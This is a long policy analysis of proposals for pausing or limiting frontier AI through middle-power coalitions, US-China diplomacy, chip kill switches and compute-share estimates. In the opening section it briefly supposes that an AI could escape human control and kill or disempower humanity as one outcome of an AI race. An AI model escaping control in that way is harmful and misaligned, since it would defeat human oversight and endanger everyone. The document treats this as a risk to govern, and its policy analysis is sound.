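A third group thinks middle powers could start without Washington or Beijing. In late 2025, Alex Amadori of ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and several co-authors published a draft agreement for doing so. Its members would use trade and sanctions to push other countries, eventually including both superpowers, into a common system of inspections and limits. The agreement is not a chip-authorization scheme, and its members would have no way to switch off an American data center.

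### Why a state that cannot win might try to stop the race

The reasoning comes from the team's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, and its lead will grow until no other country can resist it. The paper describes three ways such a race could end: one superpower dominates everyone else, the AI escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or the losing side attacks while it still can and starts a major war.

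All three are bad for a country like Britain or Japan. Traditionally, such a country would back one superpower, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid the war. Even then, its ally would have no recourse if the patron later ignored its sovereignty.

A government has to believe quite a lot to accept this. The paper concedes that events become much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate research, and in that case an ordinary American ally might do well. The claim that allies depend on American goodwill for their AI is easier to accept. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic extended its Mythos model to institutions in 15 partner countries, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access, as Winter-Levy recounts in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*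 (2026). Washington later lifted the order.

### What members would agree to

The agreement leaves inspections and limits to a framework such as MIRI's draft treaty, and adds a way to bring in more members. Members would impose comprehensive controls on exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. MIRI, which also recommends import bans, explains that companies outside an agreement could otherwise undercut those inside by skimping on safety and monitoring.

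Penalties would grow with the danger of the research. A country that continued the research outside the framework would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would list the red lines and the penalty for crossing each, so an outsider would know the penalties in advance. Because all members would respond together, no single state would have acted first, and an outsider that wanted to retaliate would have to take on the whole coalition.

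A related proposal, *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, lists France, the UK and the EU among the possible founders of an open coalition, but the coalition would deliberately keep its announced thresholds ambiguous. Fixed penalties are easier for outsiders to believe, though they also leave members less room to back down if a threat fails.

In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence. The justification is that a lead in AI, unlike one in nuclear weapons, could be decisive, a contrast Aschenbrenner also drew. Yet the same team had earlier been pessimistic about military options. Some middle powers have nuclear arsenals, but the team thought that any nuclear red line against AI research would be unclear, and that a government could not enforce it in small steps. It judged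 the resulting deterrence "exceedingly shaky".

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. This is a minimum participation clause, a treaty term that delays obligations until enough states have joined. The thresholds are meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but reachable without one. Before the agreement took effect, governments could show each other they were willing to act, without antagonizing Washington or Beijing and without paying for sanctions too weak to work.

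The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20 percent of world output, but they have about a tenth of the world's people. India alone could make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would need several countries as populous as Indonesia or Brazil.

Because neither number measures control over chips, a coalition could pass both without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea. Its export controls would then withhold very little that a superpower needed, so the plan depends on those three countries more than the percentages suggest.

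### How membership might tip

According to the paper, each new member would make staying out more expensive and joining more attractive, because it would enlarge the market where outsiders cannot sell AI services and add to the goods they cannot buy. Eventually, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, because its rival would then face the rest of the world alone. At that point, the paper argues, racing would stop being the better strategy, and if this happened early enough, the last holdouts would probably join.

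Amadori also suggests a gentler route, in which smaller countries start the effort and the United States later takes over the negotiations. Big institutions can struggle to take the initiative, so it may help if someone else has already started.

The last step of the tipping argument is demanding, because a superpower that joined would have to halt its own development as well as hurt its rival. Joining on those terms is much more appealing to the superpower that is behind, so China would be the more natural one to join first. The United States would then face a joint demand from its allies and its main rival to give up its lead, and might well resist even harder.

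Competition can also push states away while the coalition is small. MIRI warns that members have to pay for monitoring non-members, a cost that is hardest on small countries with little intelligence infrastructure. Researchers can move abroad, and companies that face less regulated competitors will lobby their governments to stay out. This reluctance could spread from one country to the next. MIRI's draft relies on the weight of the United States and China to overcome it, and a middle-power coalition would start without that weight.

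The proposal acknowledges that timing also matters. Diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early, but a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. A critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would already think this way if they expected superintelligence in two to five years.

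One author replied that this was reasonable, and was why the agreement included the right of self-defence. The author argued that severe economic measures might at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working. This makes the plan rely less on trade and more on military threats against nuclear-armed states, which looks like its weakest part.

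### Whether Washington could pick off the members

The same critic pointed out that the United States could threaten or reward each member government separately, so that leaving early looked like the best choice. The agreement assumes instead that members will share the burden of American retaliation. China also has its own ways of dealing with members one at a time.

The author agreed that the first version had not dealt with the problem and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but thought the coalition would ultimately need governments that deeply believed in the danger. The United States could easily bribe or frighten a country that had joined for more superficial reasons. It would have much less to offer leaders who thought that, even in the best case, superintelligence would leave their state dismantled under American rule.

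American officials are already trying to stop countries from joining rival AI groups. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (2026). The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. The immediate concern was a new Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had joined. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

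The draft does not name China, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the wording is broad enough to cover independent projects unconnected to Beijing. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica, so a middle-power agreement would have to draw some of its most important members from the countries Washington is telling to choose.

Some observers doubt that these countries could act as a bloc even without such pressure. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, argued in July 2026 that they had no coherent basis for alignment. Colby has an obvious interest in saying so, but Gideon Rachman, a columnist without that interest, makes a related point. His *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and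 that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

Heavy exit penalties would help only partly, because they would also make a nervous government slower to join. Conviction would do more to keep members in, and there are signs of it among legislators. Amadori reports that more than 70 British politicians from several parties have asked their prime minister to lead an international agreement banning superintelligence. That is still a much smaller commitment than a cabinet accepting American sanctions.

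The plan is most useful if middle powers become convinced of the danger before Washington does. This is plausible, since they have less to gain from the race and so less reason to dismiss the danger. If the evidence persuaded everyone at once, the United States and China could negotiate directly, and the coalition would be less necessary.

### Forethought's bargain

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also fears that middle powers will lose everything, but he recommends a very different policy. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, he assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce as much as 99 percent of world output. Before that happens, he argues, the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. He recommends that they keep supplying it with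 chips and diplomatic support, and insist on access to the best American AI in return. Their companies would pay the same prices as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

Davidson hopes access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands before it creates much value, and most of those are outside the United States. If competition kept AI prices low, a good share of the gains could go to other countries.

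Middle powers need a credible alternative to bargain with the United States, and China is the only one Davidson can see. If Washington withheld its AI and Beijing offered its own, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would currently consider. Middle powers could also make cutting them off more damaging to the United States by hosting secure data centers for American companies, using more of those companies' AI and buying shares in them.

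Even a firm deal might collapse once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. Davidson therefore suggests that the allies eventually demand kill switches on American data centers, which would let them destroy the centers if the United States broke the deal by withdrawing access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would put American and Chinese data centers within reach of the other country's forces.

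These switches would protect a trade deal, whereas Buterin's signatures would permit a pause. Governments that held the switches could presumably threaten to use them if the United States refused to slow down. Davidson doesn't propose this, but he does say that middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance. He expects the United States may refuse, because pausing would mean giving up a lot if the risk of losing control of AI is low. He also regards a pause as a stopgap.

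Timing is a problem here too, because Davidson expects the demand for kill switches to become realistic only late, once the world recognizes the stakes, but warns that the allies' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Withholding new chips could also take effect too late. It would not affect the chips already in American data centers, and if AI improved itself mainly through better software, it could advance a long way before a shortage mattered.

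His backup plan is to demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack middle powers or violate their sovereignty. He suggests that the commitment could last only two years, long enough to get through a burst of software progress, after which control over the chip supply would matter more. He acknowledges that a binding permanent version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently, and would be extremely hard for outsiders to verify.

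One reader of the plan worried that encouraging countries to play both sides would cause chaos. Another thought middle powers should fight for a long ban on advanced AI, and half-jokingly called the plan "collaborationism-maxing". A third argued that it was pointless to accept a greater risk of uncontrolled superintelligence in order to share out the future more evenly.

The third objection seems right if superintelligence is likely to escape control, since the bargain keeps supplying chips to the companies that a pause would stop. If control turns out to be manageable, Davidson's plan is the more practical of the two, because the United States would have to sell something to its allies, a much smaller concession than giving up the race.

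### Bargaining power without confrontation

Mainstream policy institutes want middle powers to cooperate on something much milder than either plan. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help them cooperate, and finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to. Brookings describes a possible coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea that would share large training runs and computing infrastructure, concentrate on robotics and industrial AI, and leave each country free to keep its American and Chinese partners. The aim is to give members enough choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

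Governments would support the coalition mainly as customers. EU public authorities buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, and Brookings proposes that members commit part of their own procurement to one another's AI suppliers.

Europe, Japan and South Korea supply equipment, materials and memory that the American chip industry needs. Both other plans require using such positions to apply pressure, but Brookings advises against it. It thinks pressure would invite the confrontation that a sensible strategy should avoid, while mutual dependence would give everyone a reason for restraint. Winter-Levy is more willing to treat control of a bottleneck as leverage, though still for the purpose of keeping access to AI, and considers such control valuable in almost every future, especially if AI advances quickly and the best models stay well ahead of cheap alternatives.

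Brookings expects Washington to react badly even to a buyers' club. Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. A coalition that threatened American companies with an embargo should expect considerably worse.

The Brookings approach would not produce a pause, and would probably lead to more AI development. It could still strengthen a later pause coalition, because countries with stocks of chips and software they can move between suppliers would be harder to coerce. But independence will take years to build. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to develop its robotics models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, all subject to American jurisdiction.

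## Where Washington and Beijing stand on binding limits

The United States and China would almost certainly both refuse to join a middle-power coalition formed today. By early December 2026, neither government had accepted a binding limit on AI development or publicly offered one to the other. President Trump rejects international control of AI almost on principle, while China praises international governance but objects to arrangements that would keep it behind the United States.

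### Trump's position

Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown from the heads of American AI companies in September. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on 14 September. He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

Eight days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 24 September, as he prepared to meet President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump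 Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Trump softened somewhat during the autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, not just systems far smarter than humans. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

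Trump's speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to interpret because news organisations reported a key word differently. Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust" in its headline. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) instead quotes "any form of globalist regulation", as does the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), citing CBS News. "Globalist" seems more likely, since it matches what he had told the United Nations.

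The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strict American laws as well as treaties, while opposition to "globalist" regulation leaves room for American rules and perhaps for a deal with one other country. In the same speech, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He told NBC that day that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

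On either wording, Buterin's scheme is close to what Trump most dislikes, because it would give international bodies control of American chips. A direct deal with Xi, as in Plan A, would at least avoid that objection.

### What Congress could do

Some members of Congress want much stricter limits on AI than the president does. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause, Newsweek reported.

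The bill has not become law, and it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. It would also limit only American developers unless other countries passed something similar, so it would face the objection that China would carry on.

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. Congress also cannot ratify a treaty that the president refuses to make. A president could avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which rests on presidential authority, but a successor could abandon it much more easily than a law.

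For the United States to join a compute pause before Trump's term ends in January 2029, he would probably have to change his mind. A more sympathetic president would still need many senators from the other party to approve a treaty.

### China's position

Xi sounds much more favourable. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He repeated the call in Shenzhen, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's warnings about regulation.

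However, China has held this position since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same phrase, and Chinese companies have continued to build more capable models since then. A government can sincerely want AI to remain under control and still think its own developers can manage this at full speed. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rebuffed the American industry's calls to slow down, which suggests Trump's remark about China's position was at least partly right.

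China has put more effort into creating institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Asia Times reports that at China's annual AI conference a year later, the government formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Beijing presents this work mainly as a way to share the technology and give developing countries a say in its rules. A body built for that purpose could conceivably host safety talks, but it would be far from having the power to switch off its members' chips.

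China's financial record is another reason for caution. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Words Without Money* (2026) finds that Chinese diplomats still praise multilateralism while withholding contributions to the United Nations and supporting cuts to its budgets. Late payments by a member would be a serious problem for Buterin's signing bodies.

The terms China set in September for its relations with Washington are probably a better guide to what it would accept. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries must respect each other's sovereignty and political systems, neither may stand above the other, and neither should seek "unilateral absolute advantage". Wang was describing the whole relationship, but if these terms were applied to AI, they would rule out Amodei's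 coalition, which depends on a large American lead.

China already admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspection altogether. Data centers are more sensitive because they may hold a company's most valuable models alongside government work, and Beijing does not appear to have said whether it would open them to inspectors. If it opened them, it would presumably insist on the same access to American sites. The joint inspections in MIRI's draft treaty would meet that demand much better than inspections by a Western coalition.

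China and the United States have each signed some voluntary statements on AI and declined to sign others. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. China declined to endorse a 2024 blueprint for military AI that the United States supported, and the United States declined to sign the statement from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, which China signed. None of these texts was binding, so China's signatures are weak evidence that it would accept a limit with inspectors and penalties.

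### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). But nobody signed anything on guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks were useful to Washington because they gave it insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to talk even for a government that has no intention of accepting limits.

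The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit later that month produced two firmer commitments. Item seven of the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establishes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The item sets no limits on AI and provides for no inspections.

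CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel, and that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

Item seven also scheduled another exchange for November. By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be an advance on exchanging views, but it would still concern how companies release AI, not how much compute they may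 use.

Bessent said that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Both governments also give up little by agreeing to it, because generals usually want to keep control of major operations anyway.

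Rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but argued in the same interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in the September talks as a sign that it feared losing the race, a view that gives Beijing little reason to make concessions.

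### Proposals from other governments

France tried to start with willing countries and companies. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since the commitments are so mild, the two governments' absence probably reflects their reluctance to join someone else's initiative more than their views on testing.

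UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in September for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Hours after Guterres first proposed it at the General Assembly, Trump told the assembly that he would reject such efforts. On 23 November Guterres gave governments a year to develop a framework and said that independent oversight should support it, Al Jazeera reported. China is easier to bring into such talks than the United States because it professes support for a UN-centered order.

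On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could each block or weaken the compact. Xi has already endorsed human control in general terms, and Trump has accepted it for major military operations, so a declaration of principle seems achievable, but independent checks would be much harder to agree on.

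### Opposition to any limit, or to a one-sided one

An official who objects only to one-sided limits should be interested in limits that inspectors could verify in both countries. By this test, Trump opposes some limits whatever China does. He told the United Nations that he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", a reason that would apply even if China had agreed to stop. His November remark about guardrails was conditional on China, which suggests some room for a mutual arrangement. But his administration has not yet publicly proposed a way to check China's compliance.

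China's objections are more clearly about inequality. It complains about American export controls and rejects any arrangement that places one country above the other. These objections don't settle whether it would accept an equal limit, and a limit could be equal in different ways. If both countries switched off 90 percent of their compute, the United States would still have far more running than China. Washington might accept that, but Beijing could see it as a permanent disadvantage. A shared ceiling on capability, as in Plan A, would suit Beijing better than an equal percentage cut, but it would suit Washington less.

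Each country's refusal also reinforces the other's, since neither has much reason to stop while the other continues. Either government might accept modest safety rules without the other. But for a cut in compute as deep as Buterin's, the least likely outcome is that only one joins, and the most likely for the next few years is that neither does.

### What would show a change of position

More speeches about human control would be weak evidence that either government would accept binding limits, since both leaders can make them without slowing anything down. A step would be stronger evidence if it required a government to give something up or made sense only as preparation for a limit.

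The people each government sends to the AI Dialogue will be one sign of how serious it is about verification. Trade officials can exchange views on risk, but a serious government would also send chip engineers, intelligence officers and people with experience of weapons inspections. A joint trial, in which each country let the other's experts check the workload of a single data center, would be better evidence. It would reveal little about either country's best models if the governments chose the site carefully. It would also show whether Beijing is willing to admit foreign inspectors, which it has so far left open.

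Funding for hardware locks could be another early sign that a government wants the option of a pause. The locks would take years to develop, so a government would have to start paying for the work soon to have that option in 2030. Requiring locks only on chips sold abroad would strengthen Washington's existing export controls, but it would be a change of policy to require them on chips in American data centers, with keys that Washington did not hold alone.

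If Republican senators supported a verified agreement with China, that would be a sign of movement toward binding limits in Washington, because a treaty needs a two-thirds Senate vote and Democrats are very unlikely to hold that many seats. In Beijing, the sign would be an official proposal that specified a limit on training or compute and how others could check China's compliance. Trump and Xi's next chance to make such an offer is in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, but they will also need time there for unresolved tariff issues.

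## How much of the world's compute a partial coalition would leave running

Unless Washington or Beijing moves that far, any pause would have to start with a partial coalition. The most it could switch off depends on how much of the world's compute its members have. *Geopolitics of AI*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that about 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else.

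### How reliable the estimate is

Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so nearly every chip crosses a border before anyone installs it. Epoch AI added domestic production data to cover chips that China both makes and uses, which don't pass through customs. 何 also reports that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its share is still rising. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average.

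Trade records have gaps, especially when chips pass through third countries inside servers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If smugglers hide a chip from Chinese customs, the records will place it in the last country that declared it.

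Ownership data offer a rough check on the customs figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) puts their holding at roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total a little above 20 million. Neither figure includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including these raises China's share to between 7 and 13 percent, or 8 to 9 percent at the median, which is close to the customs figure.

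China's true share could still be higher. The ownership data cover chips from only five designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon). TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) implies that suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei had more than a third of China's market in the first half of 2026. An earlier survey of large computing clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave China 15 percent and the United States about 75 percent, though the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese data on such clusters are lower bounds. A range of 7 to 15 percent for China seems reasonable, while the American figure barely changes between methods.

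### The largest possible cut

A coalition can cut the world's compute by at most the share that lies inside it. By Epoch AI's October figures, that share is 90 percent without China, 28 percent without the United States, and 18 percent without either.

A coalition without China would therefore just reach the low end of Buterin's 90 to 99 percent target, and only if every other country took part. If countries with a tenth of the remaining 18 percent stayed out, the coalition would lose almost two percentage points. The most it could cover would be 93 percent if China's share is 7 percent, or 85 percent if China's share is 15 percent.

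A coalition without the United States could not reach the target. No plausible error in the data would change that, because the American share of the world's compute is 72 percent and would have to be 10 percent or less. The United States acting alone could cut the total by 72 percent, more than two and a half times what all other countries could cut together.

Even the 90 percent figure overstates what a pause without China would achieve. Buterin wanted everyone to have far less compute, whereas this pause would take away all of the coalition's compute and none of China's. On these estimates, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and developers often use a little over 100,000 chips to train a leading model, so a shortage of chips would not by itself stop China from training advanced models. China would have to gather its chips into large enough sites, which may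 take some time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Why the real cut would be smaller

These ceilings assume that the coalition switches off every chip its members have. If it switches off only a fraction *c* of them, the cut is (1 − *s*) × *c*. A coalition without China would have to switch off all of its chips to reach the target.

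Chips without locks are the largest problem at first. The world's compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the coalition's compute kept growing at that rate and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would make up 60 percent of its compute after one year, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three. Without China, the locks alone could then cut the world's compute by 54 percent after one year, 76 percent after two, 84 percent after three and 89 percent after five. Slower growth would delay these cuts, because the old chips would remain a larger part of the total. To close the gap sooner, governments would have to shut down the data centers that hold unlocked chips.

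Governments would also want exemptions. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest runs cloud services, search features and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. Buterin's shared signatures would stop all these uses on locked hardware, but a government that licensed individual chips could exempt the uses it considered harmless. If the coalition exempted half of its compute, the largest possible cut without China would be 45 percent. Inspectors would have to check that nobody used the exempt chips for training, since chips that run these services can often train models too.

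Some chips would stay hidden. If a coalition without China found 98.5 percent of the chips on its own territory, the share that Plan A estimates the United States and China would find together, it could cut the world's compute by at most 88.7 percent. The cut might be smaller because many chips have no known owner.

These losses multiply. If the coalition found 98.5 percent of its members' compute, could shut down 95 percent of what it found, and exempted a tenth of that, it would switch off 84 percent of the total. The world's compute would fall by 76 percent without China, 24 percent without the United States, and 15 percent without both. The shutdown and exemption figures are only illustrative, but they are fairly optimistic for a scheme with no working hardware yet.

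### Where the chips are and who owns them

The national shares above are based on where chips are located. Companies often own chips in other countries, so shares based on ownership would give a different estimate of how many chips each government could switch off.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The American share by location is almost the same, but it covers a different set of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that these companies commonly build data centers abroad, and that other companies also own AI chips in the United States. The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

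This concentration would make an American pause easier to carry out. The US government could reach most of the world's compute with orders to five companies, including compute in countries that had not joined. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their compute without receiving an order themselves.

Foreign ownership weakens a coalition without the United States, because the 28 percent of compute outside the country includes data centers that belong to American companies. A host government could cut their power or send in inspectors, but the US government could order the owners to resist and could retaliate on their behalf. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that neither where a company is headquartered nor where it operates is enough to establish government control. If American companies owned a third of the 18 percent located outside both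 the United States and China, and the middle powers were unwilling to act against it, the largest cut they could make would fall to 12 percent of the world's compute.

With China outside, the coalition could still shut off the compute that Chinese companies rent in data centers on its members' territory, which would help a little. It could not shut off the chips inside China, whoever designed or sold them.

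### How the outside share would grow during a pause

Epoch AI finds that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total capacity has grown at a similar pace, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

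The table below shows how much compute would still be running, as a percentage of the world's total on the day the pause began. It assumes that the coalition switches off all its compute and that the holdout's compute had been growing at the world's rate. In the "steady" column, the holdout keeps adding as much each quarter as it did in the last quarter before the pause, which at recent growth rates is about a fifth of the stock it had when the pause began. In the "growing" column, its additions continue to rise 2.5-fold a year.

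| Absent | Largest cut at the start | Running at the start | Running after two years, steady | Running after two years, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| United States | 28% | 72% | 190% | 450% |
| Both | 18% | 82% | 216% | 513% |

Without China, the 90 percent cut would shrink to 74 percent in the steady case and 37 percent in the growing one. If the holdout could add no chips, the cut would stay at 90 percent. To keep a 90 percent cut for two years while outsiders' compute grew 2.5-fold a year, no more than 1.6 percent of the world's compute could be outside the coalition at the start.

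China's past growth has been almost that fast. Chip Briefing reports that the recorded holdings of Chinese companies rose nearly fivefold, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. Many of those chips came from American designers, who would presumably stop selling to China during a pause, so the outcome depends heavily on how many chips China could make itself.

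If only the United States stayed out, its compute would exceed the pre-pause world total within four to six months, even though the coalition had given up its own AI. If China stayed out too, the two countries' combined compute would exceed that total in about three months.

The danger that remains under a partial pause is better measured by the amount of compute still running than by its share of what would have existed without a pause, because what a developer can train depends on the chips it has. A defender of partial pauses could object that the whole world's compute would also have grown about sixfold in two years without any pause, so a China that grew equally fast would still have only a tenth of what would otherwise have existed. That share is a fair measure of how much compute the pause prevented.

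The growth would also matter after the pause. If the coalition stopped installing chips, China's share of the world's AI chips, running or not, would rise from 10 percent to about 23 percent in the steady case and 41 percent in the growing one. The coalition could avoid this by building more data centers and leaving them switched off. But Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, and companies would be unlikely to pay that for chips they could not use unless governments covered much of the cost.

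### Whether refused chips would go to the holdout

A pause would remove most of the coalition's demand for AI chips, but factories could still make them. If the members stopped buying and did nothing else, the holdout might get the chips they would have bought.

If the United States stayed out, American companies would be the most likely buyers of the chips that coalition members gave up. They took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so if everyone else paused and they bought the remaining 22 percent, their supply of new compute would rise by 28 percent. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, which suggests that American companies would buy as many as they could house and power. A pause might then speed up AI development in the United States, the country with the most advanced AI, unless members with chip factories also withheld their chips from it.

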